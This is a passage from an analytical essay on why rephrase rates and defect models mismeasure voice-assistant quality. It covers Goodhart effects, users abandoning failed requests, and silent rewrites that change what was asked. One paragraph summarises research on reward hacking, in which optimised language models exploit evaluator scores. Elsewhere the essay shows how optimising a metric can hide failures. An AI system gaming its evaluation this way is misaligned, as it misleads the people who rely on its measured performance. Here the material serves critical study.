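Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, and two of them fit automatic rewriting closely.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from selecting on noisy estimates. Choosing the changes with the best measured results also selects for good luck. Suppose a team tests 100 changes that have no effect, and each measured effect has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. The best of them will appear to cut the rephrase rate by about half a percentage point. A system that compares huge numbers of possible rewrites, many with little data, is highly prone to this error.

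*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. For example, if real effects vary about as much as the noise does, one should expect half of a measured improvement to be real. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the effect cannot be avoided with any inexact measure. Both can be right, because the correction gives a realistic forecast of how much the chosen changes will help on average, but some of those changes will still not help.

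Selection of this kind can do good despite the noise. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy and model optimisation as keeping only cases where the proxy exceeds a rising threshold. When goal and discrepancy both follow a normal distribution, the expected value of the goal rises with the threshold at a rate of

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

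where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the discrepancy and *c* their covariance. If *a* is larger than *b*, the rate is always positive. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign*: among the very best scores, the proxy no longer separates better from worse, but pushing it up still improves the goal.

For rewriting, the goal is a fall in defects, and the discrepancy is any fall in rephrasing that has another cause. The two are unlikely to be independent. A rewrite that replaces an error message with a confident wrong answer may add defects while making users less likely to rephrase, which makes *c* negative. If such rewrites are common and their effect on rephrasing is large, *a* + *c* can drop below zero, and then harder selection makes the assistant worse. Whether that has happened in any product depends on the mix of candidate rewrites, which can't be derived from the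 formula.

*Causal* Goodhart means acting on the signal instead of its cause. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who raises test scores by altering the grades, without teaching the pupils anything. A failure by the assistant raises the rephrase rate only if the user notices it and tries again, and the detector counts the new attempt. Fixing failures therefore lowers the rate, but so does making errors less noticeable, making retries less worthwhile, or shortening the time limit for a rephrase.

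The rephrase rate can fall without a fall in failures even if nobody intends it. Selecting changes by their effect on the rate does not distinguish those that prevent failures from those that make users less likely to rephrase after one. Statistical corrections for noise don't solve this, because the fall in rephrasing is real and would appear again in a second experiment.

*Extremal* Goodhart arises when optimisation moves a system outside the range in which the proxy was known to work. It may matter once the easy repairs are done. Suppose the 200 defects per 1,000 requests at the baseline consist of 150 obvious ones, which lead to a rephrase 75% of the time, and 50 quiet ones, which do so 15% of the time. The average is 60%, as in the table. A team that follows the rephrase rate will work on the obvious defects first. If it fixes 100 of them, the rate falls to 7.2%. Someone who still assumed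 an average of 60% would infer that about 74 defects remain, when there are 100 and half of them are quiet. The rate therefore overstates the real improvement, and does so more as the team fixes more of the obvious defects.

The last variant, *adversarial* Goodhart, requires people who exploit the measure for their own goals. Users gain nothing by distorting a rephrase rate, so this variant would apply mainly if a company rewarded its teams for lowering the rate.

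### When worse results improved Bing's figures

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search more often to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ads had become more useful relative to the results. Two of Microsoft's main long-term goals for Bing were its share of all search queries and its revenue per search, so by these measures the broken version looked like a large improvement.

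Bing wanted the number of queries to rise, whereas the developers of a voice assistant want rephrases to fall. A team trying to reduce queries would have caught this bug at once. But Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of queries into the number of users, the sessions per user and the distinct queries per session, and saw a problem with that target too. More queries in a session may mean that users are struggling to finish a task, but fewer may mean that they have abandoned it. They concluded that a search engine should minimise queries per session only "subject to the task being successfully completed".

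This rule requires knowing whether each task succeeded. Anyone who knows that already knows the share of tasks that failed, so the number of queries adds information only about effort. Kohavi and colleagues noted that even identifying tasks was hard. *Joint goal segmentation and goal success prediction on multi-domain conversations*, a later paper by Amazon researchers, describes a model that divides a conversation with a voice assistant into goals and predicts whether the user achieved each one. Measured against a benchmark built from three rounds of human annotation, the model was as accurate as a single round. This is useful, but both annotators and the model can miss a failure when the log contains no trace of the user's disappointment.

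Kohavi and colleagues recommended sessions per user as the main measure for experiments, which should rise when people are satisfied because they come back. The number of users was unsuitable because the design of an experiment fixes it. Sessions per user has a clear advantage over a rephrase rate because it does not depend on users reacting to a particular failure on the spot. Someone who gives up silently and uses the service less will still lower it.

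Dmitriev and Wu (2016), in *Measuring Metrics*, later tested common measures at Bing on past experiments that a panel had labelled as good or bad for users, based on user studies, feedback and existing metrics. Sessions per user agreed with the labels less often than any other measure compared, mostly because it hardly ever moved by a statistically significant amount. People's need for web search is fairly constant, so a rise means winning searches from a competitor, and few changes do that within a short experiment.

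Dmitriev and Wu also found that queries per session agreed with the labels better when fewer queries counted as an improvement. This is good evidence for measures like the rephrase rate, since better search results usually did mean less reformulation. But the agreement score they mostly used counted the experiments where a measure agreed with the label and ignored those where it disagreed. The panel also judged changes that teams had made for many different reasons. A measure can agree with user value across such changes and still fail on changes that a system has picked for their effect on that measure, as happened with the rare answer in the text-generator example.

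### Optimising a defect model instead

A serious objection to applying the formula to Amazon's rewriting systems is that they did not optimise the raw rephrase rate. Ponnusamy and colleagues report that in the 2022 version of the Markov system, a defect model labels the logs before the chain learns from them. Such a model uses more evidence than a count of rephrases, so it should be harder to game.

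Gupta, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *RoBERTaIQ*, describe an Amazon defect model in detail. It takes the text of a conversation, including the turns that follow the one under judgement, and the time between turns. About 500,000 annotated conversations served as training data. Two of their examples show how it can improve on a rephrase count:

- A user asks for "maj and dragons", hears that Alexa cannot find it and says nothing more. The annotation is a defect, although nobody rephrased.
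- A user asks for "Hello", gets the song by Pop Smoke, and asks for the one by Adele 60 seconds later. The annotation for the first answer is satisfactory, on the reasoning that the user wanted to hear both songs. If the second request comes after six seconds, the same answer is a defect.

The first example deals with much of the problem in *r*. When Alexa openly fails, the model can record a defect whether or not the user tries again, so the score no longer improves when discouraged users stop retrying. The second example deals with part of the problem in *f*, because timing helps distinguish a new request from a retry.

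The model helps much less with *n*. In the Pop Smoke example, the assistant gives the same answer both times, and the label depends on how quickly the user objected. A user would count as satisfied if they were in the next room for the first minute, did not know the Adele song well enough to notice the mistake at once, or never noticed it. The model also helps much less with *r* when the user doesn't complain. Someone who hears the wrong song, sighs and lets it play gives the model no evidence of the failure.

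A friction rate therefore has the same structure as a rephrase rate. If *d* is the share of answers that are defective, *s* is the share of defects the model flags and *q* is the share of good answers it flags by mistake, the friction rate is *ds* + (1 − *d*)*q*. With 20% defects, an *s* of 0.60 and a *q* of 0.04 would match the results Park, Yuan and colleagues reported for their combined system, and would give a friction rate of 15.2%. If a change raised defects to 22% but made them harder to detect, so that the model found only half, the friction rate would fall to 14.1%. The values after the change are again illustrative, but nothing in the design of a defect model keeps *s* constant when the assistant starts making different kinds of errors.

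*q* also varies from one use to another. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* tested whether the average of a model's turn-by-turn defect scores could identify bad conversations. On familiar types of request, the average found 54% of them, and 84% of its flags were correct. On questions about shopping products, it found 77%, but only 39% of its flags were correct. If shopping questions became more common, the share of conversations flagged could change even if the assistant answered them as well as before. A model trained on judgements of whole conversations did better on both sets, finding 83% and 80% of the bad conversations, though fewer than half of its flags on shopping were correct.

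Dissatisfaction is still hard to infer from what users write next, even with newer language models. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which users had marked the responses that disappointed them. They tried to predict these marks from the user's next message, and scored each method by its precision averaged over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score 17.8%. The best methods reached about 33%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, given the user's message alone, reached about 26%. The data set is small and consists of typed chat, so the figures do not transfer to voice assistants. But the test was easier in one respect than detecting all dissatisfaction, because it excluded users who left after a bad answer and so sent no further message to classify.

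Using a defect model to select rewrites also exposes that model to Goodhart effects. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how language models exploit the scores used to train them, reports that high scores go with real quality early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes a system towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score becomes unreliable. Picking rewrites from a list is milder optimisation than training a language model, but it has the same weakness. Annotated conversations from before a rewriter's release contain few of the mistakes that the rewriter introduces, so a defect model trained on them has had little chance to learn to recognise those mistakes.

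## Users who give up instead of trying again

A rephrase rate counts a failed request the same as a successful one if the user gives up instead of trying again. The size of this error depends on *r*, the probability that a user who notices a failure tries again. Alexa's rewriting system made a similar error because it counted most interactions that ended with the user saying nothing more as successes, including some where the user had given up.

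### Good and bad abandonment

*Abandonment* means ending an attempt without a rephrase. It is *good* if the user was satisfied and *bad* if the user gave up. The distinction comes from research on web search, where abandonment meant seeing a page of results and clicking none of them, sometimes because the page already showed the answer. Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues applied it to Microsoft's Cortana in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2016). In one example, a user asks whether to take a jacket tomorrow, and Cortana replies that they could probably go without one. The user has no reason to say or tap anything else, so the abandonment is good.

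The user may be just as content to stop there if the forecast is wrong. *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues, 2023) includes a similar case. A user asked when a local Taco Bell closed, heard that it was open until 1am, drove there and found that it had closed at 11:30pm. The user was satisfied when the conversation ended, so the abandonment was good, but the wrong answer was still a defect. The assistant's log could not record what the user discovered at the restaurant.

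It can be hard to tell whether a user has rephrased a request or given up on it, even with the full text of the conversation. *Predicting User Engagement Status for Online Evaluation of Intelligent Assistants* (Meng, Yue and Glass, 2020) reproduces a Google Home conversation in which a user says "Turn off Aiden's room", hears an apology, and then says "Turn off my bedroom", which works. The annotators treated the first request as abandoned. But if Aiden was the one speaking, both requests meant the same room and the second was a rephrase. The same user then fails to turn off "the big light" and asks for the song "La Bamba" instead, which is bad abandonment even though the conversation continues and ends with two successes.

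People may also finish the task without the assistant. Baughan and colleagues interviewed someone who wanted the nearest Pizza Hut and kept getting one in another city. After asking a couple of times, the interviewee looked up the address on a phone and left. This is also bad abandonment, because the user reached the goal only by giving up on the assistant. On a smart speaker, the log would show no further speech, as it does after a correct answer.

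The hardest case to detect is a user who never makes that kind of request again. Another interviewee, whose assistant cut off dictated text messages, stopped having the problem after mostly giving up dictating them. No measure counts the requests that people no longer make. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 requests are easy and fail 10% of the time, while the other 100 are hard and fail 60% of the time. The overall failure rate is 15%. If users stop making the hard requests, it falls to 10%, although the assistant hasn't changed. Even annotators who judged every remaining request correctly would report an improvement.

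### How many failures end without a retry

Silence alone is little help in telling which kind of abandonment has occurred. Kiseleva and colleagues gave Cortana users search tasks whose answers could appear directly on the results page, such as converting a measurement or finding a team's score. After cleaning, they had 274 tasks from 55 people. They classed 194 as satisfactory and 70 as unsatisfactory, which leaves ten unexplained. Only 31 of the 607 queries led to a click, so at least 163 of the satisfactory tasks and 39 of the unsatisfactory ones involved no click. The lack of a click is therefore consistent with either outcome. The 576 queries without a click include some that users went on to reword, so they do not show how often people gave up.

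Meng and colleagues tried to separate the outcomes by labelling each thing a user said in one of four ways:

- *fulfilment*: the assistant understood the request and carried it out;
- *continuation*: the assistant understood, but needed more information to finish;
- *reformulation*: the assistant misunderstood, and the user repeated or reworded the request in the next turn;
- *abandonment*: the assistant failed, and the user left or moved on to something else.

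In this scheme abandonment is always bad, because good abandonment counts as fulfilment. Annotators labelled 1,000 conversations from each of four systems: two research phone lines for restaurant and tourist information, Yahoo's text-message assistant Captain, and Google Home. Two people labelled each conversation and a third settled disagreements. Agreement was 0.79, compared with 0.16 among annotators who marked where new goals began in Alexa sessions. Judging what happened to a request seems easier than deciding where one goal ends and the next starts.

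| System | Reformulation, share of turns | Abandonment, share of turns | Share of failed turns that users abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant phone line | 21.9% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Tourist phone line | 20.4% | 3.6% | 15% |
| Yahoo Captain | 14.9% | 6.6% | 31% |
| Google Home | 10.6% | 11.4% | 52% |

Google Home did twice as well as the restaurant line when judged by reformulation alone. But the two had similar shares of failed turns, 22.0% and 24.4%, once abandonment was included. Most of the apparent advantage arose because Google Home users were much more likely to drop a failed request. Meng and colleagues attribute the higher abandonment to the wider range and greater difficulty of what people asked Google Home to do. The figures are for systems from before 2020 and exclude failures that neither the user nor an annotator reading the text could spot, such as wrong closing times.

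The researchers combined their labels into a single score for each session, the average of a success rate and an efficiency rate. For tasks of one or two turns, efficiency is one minus the share of turns labelled as reformulation. If a user fails once and leaves, the session has a success rate of 0 and an efficiency of 1, so it scores 0.5. If the user tries again, fails again and then leaves, efficiency drops to 0.5 and the score to 0.25. An assistant could therefore raise its score without helping anyone, by discouraging second attempts that would have failed.

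Meng and colleagues also trained models to assign the labels automatically. The best model labeled about 84% of turns correctly, compared with 60% for always guessing the most common label, but the models were least accurate on failures. Of 50 misclassified Google Home turns the researchers examined, 22 were reformulations and 21 were abandonments. The models did better when they were given what the user said next, but there is no next utterance when a user walks away. Words such as "sorry" in the assistant's reply were also among the strongest clues.

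### Predicting who was dissatisfied

Devices with screens record more than speech. In a companion paper, *Predicting User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2016), Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues tested how much these extra signals help predict satisfaction. Sixty people carried out spoken search tasks, such as planning a night out, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. They rated 36% of the conversations 3 or below, which the researchers counted as dissatisfied.

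A classifier that used only the number of queries and the pattern of clicks found 30% of the unsatisfactory conversations. When it could also detect consecutive requests that sounded alike, it found 66%. Adding touch signals, such as how far people scrolled and how long each answer stayed on screen, raised this to 73%. In each case, 70% to 74% of the conversations it flagged were unsatisfactory.

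Repetition was therefore the most useful addition, which supports treating rephrases as evidence of failure. But the setting probably made repetition more common. Participants had an assigned task and were receiving a gift card, so they had more reason to persist than people at home, even though the researchers told them they could stop if they became frustrated. A classifier that relies on repetition would be less likely to detect dissatisfied users who leave after one attempt, and a smart speaker without a screen has no touch signals to make up for this.

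In the earlier Cortana paper, people could get what they asked for and still be unhappy. When users controlled the phone, for example by making a call, completing the task correlated with satisfaction at 0.59. For web search, the correlation was only 0.10, while effort correlated with satisfaction at −0.65. Someone who stops after finally finding an answer has not given up, but may still be dissatisfied.

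Language models that read whole conversations can still miss most dissatisfied users. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to analyse 70,450 customer-support conversations from an online fundraising platform. The model classified each customer's tone and separately estimated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Customers had rated 3,911 of the conversations themselves, giving 355 of them a 3 or lower. The model classified the tone as negative in 30% of these low-rated conversations, and its satisfaction estimate flagged 31%. The estimate's main advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms. Of the conversations it flagged, 51% had low ratings, compared with 29% of those flagged for negative tone.

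Many of the customers the model missed had stayed polite. One wrote a few civil messages about a refund that would not go through, thanked the agent and then gave the lowest rating, calling the process "too convoluted". The model had estimated this customer's satisfaction at 4. Another customer, whose tone the model classed as neutral, left the same rating with the remark "I didn't figure it out. I gave up". The remark came with the rating, so it was not in the conversation the model read.

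Potteiger works for Dimension Labs, a company that offers this kind of analysis, though a detection rate of about three in ten does little to promote it. The rate may not apply to voice assistants, since the study used typed conversations about support problems. Customers rated only 5.6% of the conversations, and those who did were somewhat more positive than the rest. The study excluded conversations of fewer than three messages, so it left out the customers who gave up fastest.

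### A search engine made worse on purpose

None of these studies followed people long enough to see whether failures changed what they asked for later. Song, Shi and Fu (2013) did so in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, by deliberately making a large commercial search engine worse. Their experiment ran for 47 days in early 2011 and randomly split 2.2 million users in the United States into two groups of about the same size. The control group kept the normal results, while the treatment group got results from an older, less accurate ranking system. For the query "yahoo email", the normal system put the right page first, and the older one put Yahoo's home page first, followed by two pages of little relevance.

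On the first day, people in the treatment group were already making more unique queries per session than the control group, 3.66 compared with 3.57. The gap stayed at around 1% for the first two weeks. A team that watched reformulation would have noticed the damage at once. Sessions per user, the measure Kohavi and colleagues recommended for Bing, was misleading at first. It rose in the treatment group for three days before declining, and the drop took almost two weeks to become statistically significant.

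These averages understate the effect on people who got bad results. Almost every query returned a different top ten, but the top three, which people mostly look at, often stayed the same. Song and colleagues therefore had human assessors grade the results and found about 450 queries for which the older system's top three were much worse. They then selected users who first made one of these queries after the third week of the experiment, 5,134 in the treatment group and 5,287 in the control group. The two groups had behaved alike until then, which makes the later differences more credible.

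For about a week after seeing the bad results, the affected users made more unique queries per day than the control group. Their number of queries then declined, falling below the control group's over the following weeks. Their daily sessions fell by 5% in the first few days and by 20% at the worst point. They also turned to easier searches. *Navigational* queries, such as "facebook", are those where the user wants a particular site, and the study identified them by how strongly clicks were concentrated on the top three results. Their share rose from an average of 42% before the bad results to 52% afterwards. It reached 57% among people who had made more than two of the queries that returned bad results, against 49% among those who had made one or two. This last comparison is not randomised, because users chose their own queries.

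Average daily sessions per affected user fell by about 7%, and unique queries by about 9%. The company rescaled the published figures to protect its data, so the changes are more informative than the levels. Because queries fell more than sessions, queries per session must have fallen by about 2%. This rough calculation from averages suggests that a measure of reformulation would eventually have shown an improvement among the people most exposed to the worse system.

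Click-through rate, the share of queries followed by a click, also recovered while the results stayed bad. It dropped during the first week, when affected users were rewording their queries without success. It then returned to roughly the control group's level as they made more navigational queries, which the ranking could still handle.

They did not stop using the search engine altogether at a higher rate. Over the whole experiment, people in the treatment group were active on 4.500 days on average, compared with 4.515 in the control group, a small but statistically significant difference. The time between a user's first and last active day was about 11 days in both groups. Many people in the treatment group saw few noticeably worse results, so this comparison could have missed some departures among those who saw the most. But the main response appears to have been to keep using the search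 engine for simple things and use it less for the rest. Song and colleagues suggest that people may have taken harder searches to a competitor, but the logs could not show this.

The researchers also tried to predict which regular users would search less the following week. The number of sessions in earlier weeks predicted this only about as well as random guessing. A classifier that also used clicks, session length and other behaviour was right 72% of the time, in a sample where guessing would be right half the time. The most informative signals were based on clicks and session length.

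### What carries over to voice assistants

The order of events in web search is likely to carry over to voice assistants, since it does not depend on typing. People first put in more effort, then learn what the system cannot do and stop asking for it. The same fault can therefore raise the rephrase rate in its first week and lower it a month later. The size and timing of these changes are much less likely to carry over. A search page offers ten results, so a user can often get past a poor first result without another query, while a spoken reply usually offers only one. Switching search engines is also easier than replacing a speaker, so people who lose patience with a voice assistant may be more inclined to use their phone instead. And a voice assistant without a screen has no clicks from which to predict that someone is about to use it less.

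Baughan and colleagues studied voice assistants specifically, but they relied on people's memories and imagined situations rather than logs. They collected 199 failures from 107 users of assistants such as Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant, and sorted them into 12 categories. They also interviewed 12 users and asked 268 people to rate how much they would trust an assistant after failures from the collection.

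The interviewees often stopped using the assistant for the kind of task that had gone wrong, but only for what the researchers call "a short period of time", which the study does not quantify. One interviewee, whose assistant sometimes picked the wrong name, would make the next couple of calls by hand before trying it again. Some people avoided only a narrow set of tasks. Someone who had struggled to find a particular sweater by voice still used the assistant to shop for groceries, and someone whose assistant could not recognise the band name 100 gecs still used it for other music.

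These findings are more optimistic than some earlier research that Baughan and colleagues cite, where repeated failures led people to use their assistants only for simple tasks or abandon them entirely. The choice of participants may explain part of the difference, since they all still used a voice assistant regularly and the study therefore could not include anyone who had given up for good. Its survey results do resemble the shift towards easy searches. After reading about a failure, people rated their trust in the assistant at 3.29 out of 5 for playing a song, 2.34 for texting a colleague, and 1.56 for transferring money.

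A rephrase rate is likely to miss some of the failures that did the most harm to trust. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated how capable the assistant seemed at an average of 38.5 after it kept listening for too long, 41.2 after it failed to wake up, and 62.6 after it misread an ambiguous request. An assistant that does not wake up has no request to log, however many times the user calls it. In one of the cases where the assistant kept listening, the user got tired of waiting and turned off the lights by hand.

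### Whether some groups give up more than others

Speech recognition works less well for some people than for others. If the people it serves worst also give up sooner, the rephrase rate will hide the difference. Suppose an assistant fails on 10% of one group's requests, and these users retry after 75% of the failures. It fails on 25% of another group's requests, but these users have learned to expect little and retry after only 30% of the failures. Leaving aside rephrases after good answers, the rephrase rate is 7.5% for both groups, although the assistant fails the second group two and a half times as often.

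Decisions based on the rate would then favour the first group. Fixing 100 of its failures would remove 75 rephrases, while fixing 100 of the second group's would remove 30, so a team choosing between them would help the people who were already better served. Automatic rewriting could widen the gap, because a system that learns from successful rephrases gets fewer examples from people who rarely rephrase. If the second group also starts using the assistant less, it will have even less weight in an average over all requests.

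Interviews by Baughan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that people do give up in this way. One interviewee who tried to play songs in other languages said it had never worked and concluded that the assistant could not understand them in a different language. According to the study, people who blamed a transcription error on the language they were using stopped using the assistant in that language. The study interviewed only a handful of native English speakers, so it is weak evidence about people who have no better-recognised language to fall back on.

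Direct comparisons between groups would be more useful evidence, but these studies don't include any. In the Cortana research, 45% of participants were not native English speakers, but Kiseleva and colleagues compared satisfaction between types of task, not types of speaker. Meng and colleagues labelled conversations by what was said, without information about who said it. The effect could even be the reverse, since people who are used to being misheard may have become more persistent, or better at finding a pronunciation that works. To find out, researchers could have people listen to recordings and identify the requests that an assistant misheard, then compare how often different groups tried again after the same kind of error.

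## Rewrites that change what the user asked for

A user may also stop without rephrasing because the assistant did something, though not what they asked for. Automatic rewriting can cause this directly, since it replaces a request without telling the user. A rewrite can have four outcomes:

| Outcome | Example | Does the user get what they asked for? | Why no rephrase follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | "Play shadow by lady gaga" becomes "play shallow by lady gaga" | Yes | The right song plays |
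| Harmless paraphrase | "Turn the volume to half" becomes "volume five" | Yes | Alexa understands the new wording |
| Accepted substitute | A user wants one album, hears another by the same artist and lets it play | No | The user settles for it |
| Unnoticed error | A user asks about the weather in Paw Paw and hears the forecast for Portage | No | The user takes the answer to be right |

All four lower the rephrase rate if people used to hear an error message and try again. Suppose 100 people used to rephrase after some kind of failure. A rewriter now gives 70 of them the right thing, 20 a substitute they put up with, and 10 a wrong answer they don't notice. The number of rephrases falls by 100, but 30 people still don't get what they asked for.

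### How a system learns the wrong request

Ponnusamy and colleagues judged 5,679 of their Markov chain's rewrites and found 93.4% accurate, with 12 that improved the user's experience for each one that made it worse. One of the two bad rewrites among their examples changed "play carter five by lil wayne" to "play carter four by lil wayne", an earlier album. They attribute this to a period when the newer album was unavailable and people who failed to get it asked for something similar. The chain counted these substitutions as evidence that people wanted the older album.

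This evidence can persist after the problem that produced it is fixed. Suppose that while the newer album was missing, 40% of the people who asked for it settled for the older one and the rest gave up, and that once it arrived, every request for it succeeded. If the system learns from the latest 90 days of logs, with equal numbers asking each day and no rewrite yet in place, the older album keeps the higher score until the newer one has been available for about 26 days. Until then, the chain would recommend replacing a request that now works every time. Even while the newer album was missing, the rewrite would have given the older one to the 60% who gave up rather than settle for it.

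The other bad example turned "play swaggy playlist" into "shuffle my songs". The original request had failed, and users had then tried many different things. For example, if 60 out of 100 such users try again, split evenly among 20 different requests, three people make each request. If one of the three succeeds and the other two settle for "shuffle my songs", which works, each specific request scores 0.01. The generic request scores 0.40 because it collects people from all 20 groups. It therefore becomes the rewrite even if one of the specific requests was the correct name of the playlist.

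Ponnusamy and colleagues consider generic errors easy to correct with rules or a trained model that ranks the chain's proposals. They call rewrites that change the song or artist "tricky to detect", because changing the interpretation often helps. One of their good rewrites turned "play island ninety point five" into "play island ninety eight point five", which corrected the user's mistake about a radio station. Like the Carter rewrite, it alters a single number. A checker cannot tell the two apart from the words alone, because it has to know what the user could have meant. The designers relied on a later statistical comparison of friction rates to remove bad rewrites.

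Researchers working on newer rewriting systems have begun to measure this kind of error separately. *WeFair* (2026), a paper on personalised rewriting for short-video search, gives the example of someone who searches for "crepe cake" and has recently watched videos of people eating, but looked at recipe tutorials some time ago. Adding "how to make" to the search has some support in this history but changes the task, which the paper calls *intent drift*. Adding "dairy-free" has no support in the history, so it counts as a hallucination. The Carter rewrite resembles intent drift. Many users had moved from one album to the other, so a check that only tests whether the logs support a rewrite would approve it.

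### Does acceptance show satisfaction?

When an assistant silently rewrites a request and plays the older album, the lack of a recorded objection doesn't establish that the user was satisfied. The user may not have heard the album, may not have been able to object, or may in fact have objected. Even a user who heard it and chose not to object may have been dissatisfied.

People often miss speech recognition errors when the text is read back to them. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2024), 48 people read short sentences aloud, listened once to a synthetic voice reading back what the software had recognised, and said whether it matched. At normal speed, they judged 80% of the sentences correctly, including those with no errors. Across all the playback methods tested, they located 49% of the individual errors, with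 rates of 62% for missing words, 49% for wrong words and 2% for added words. Yet 94% said errors were easy to identify at normal speed. Hong, Vaing and colleagues, in *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio*, cite an earlier study in which sighted listeners also caught about half of the errors.

These listeners knew the correct sentence and were checking for mistakes, whereas someone at home may be cooking or talking. But a wrong album lasts much longer than a wrong word, so users have more chances to notice it. The experiment is better evidence about short spoken replies, such as an alarm time or a contact's name, than about music.

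Users who notice a mistaken rewrite may find it hard to correct. Alexa's lookup table matched exact text, so anyone who repeated "play carter five by lil wayne" word for word would have received the same rewrite. To avoid it, they would have needed a wording that was not in the table, without knowing that the table existed. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for designers of voice applications, warns that users who hear a mistaken assumption in a reply may not know how to correct it or may be reluctant to try.

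Whether a user appears to have objected also depends on what the system recognises as an objection. In *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001) analysed 120 telephone conversations with two Dutch train-timetable systems. When a system asked users to confirm something wrong, only 56.6% of the replies contained "no" or an equivalent. Users could also object by giving the right information. The analysis excluded cases where users accepted a wrong result, by accident or on purpose, so it does not show how common acceptance was.

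A user's silence is especially hard to interpret in shopping. Haramaty, Karnin and colleagues report in *Extended conversion* (2023) that voice-shopping interactions often end without any immediate signal from the user, and that some people start with a voice device and finish elsewhere.

Even if a user heard the substitute, knew how to object and chose not to, this shows only that objecting did not seem worth the effort. The user may like the older album as much as the newer one, or may just prefer it to another failed attempt. Users who asked for the older album themselves at least knew that their first request had failed, whereas someone who gets it through a silent rewrite may not know that the newer album is available.

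### When a substitute is better than an error message

The best reply to these doubts is that offering no substitute may be worse. If an assistant cannot play the newer album, many people would rather hear the older one than an apology, and a rule against all substitutes would prevent the assistant from playing it.

In *Answering Unanswered Questions through Semantic Reformulations in Spoken QA*, Faustini, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested rewriting on a million questions that a leading voice assistant had failed to answer. One of their methods makes a question more general, so that "Do poisonous pythons live in Miami?" becomes "Do snakes live in Florida?" This produced an answer for 14.3% of the questions. In a smaller sample, annotators compared the answers with the original questions and judged 49% to be exact, 22% related and 29% irrelevant. If those shares hold for the whole test set,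 about 143 of every 1,000 unanswered questions would get an answer, and counting answered questions would treat all of them as improvements even though about 42 of the answers would be irrelevant.

Most of the new answers were useful, which is a strong argument for allowing substitutes. But a related answer can mislead someone who does not know the question has changed. A plain "yes" to the question about snakes in Florida would sound like a "yes" about poisonous pythons in Miami. The assistant could avoid this without an extra turn by saying "There are snakes in Florida."

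The version that Faustini and colleagues deployed had two safeguards that Alexa's lookup table lacked. It rewrote a question only after the original went unanswered, so it could not replace a request that would have worked. The developers also asked some users each day whether the answer was relevant, and report results at least as good as those from the annotators. Users' responses are better evidence of satisfaction than silence, though people who do not know the right answer cannot always tell whether the one they heard was relevant.

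Purchases are also better evidence than silence, because the customer has to act and pay. Amazon Science's *Why do customers buy seemingly irrelevant products?* describes customers who asked Alexa to "buy burgers". Annotators considered Angus burgers relevant and a stuffed-burger press irrelevant, but customers occasionally bought the press and never the burgers. In a test on 1,500 queries, always choosing the relevant product led to clearly fewer purchases than choosing whichever of two products sold better. An annotator who only compares the wording of a request with the result may therefore reject substitutes that customers want.

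Still, the customers who made these purchases may not have found what they originally wanted. They were more likely to buy a seemingly irrelevant product if it was popular or cheap, and the researchers suggest that very specific requests led people to settle for an approximate match. Voice assistants can also encourage settling by how they offer products. According to Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), an assistant usually describes only one product and adds it to the cart by default. Accepting that product is weaker evidence of a customer's preferences than choosing it from a page of alternatives.

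### What a wrong rewrite can cost

The case for accepting substitutes is strongest for music, which supplied many of Amazon's published examples. Other mistakes come to light later and are harder to undo:

| Wrong rewrite | When the user is likely to find out | What it takes to put right |
|---|---|---|
| An older album plays | Within seconds or minutes | "Stop" and another request |
| An alarm is set for 7:50 instead of 7:15 | The next morning | The lost time is gone |
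| The wrong product goes into an order | At checkout or on delivery | A cancellation or return |
| A message goes to the wrong James | When he replies, or never | An explanation, after he has read it |

The wrong album is the only mistake likely to make the user rephrase within 45 seconds, unless the assistant reads the other details back and the user catches an error in them.

A simple calculation shows when an assistant should ask first. Let *p* be the probability that a rewrite is right, *L* the cost to the user of acting on a wrong one, and *c* the cost of answering a question. If the answer always settles the matter, asking costs *c* each time and acting silently costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. The assistant should ask if

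(1 − p) L > c

At the 93.4% accuracy that Ponnusamy and colleagues measured, asking the user first is worthwhile if a mistake would be more than about 15 times as bad as the question. Having to say "stop" and repeat a request for a song probably falls below that threshold, while sending a private message to the wrong person can be far above it. The accuracy is an average over distinct rewrites, so a real system would need an estimate for each one.

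Nuance similarly recommends that the application mention the assumed choice and carry on when confidence is high and a mistake would do little harm. When confidence is low, or the next step is irreversible or involves a payment, the application should ask and wait for an answer.

### The price of asking

Confirmation questions can add friction, as the designers of Alexa's rewriting system feared. *Lexical Acquisition during Dialogues through Implicit Confirmation* (Komatani, Ono and colleagues, 2022) reports a user study in which repeating the same type of question annoyed people even when its content was correct. A question can also make a transcript worse. In *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026), which tests targeted questions about misheard speech, a system asked what a speaker had said between "click menu" and "right clicking". The speaker answered "Menu", and the corrected transcript lost a word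 that the original had right.

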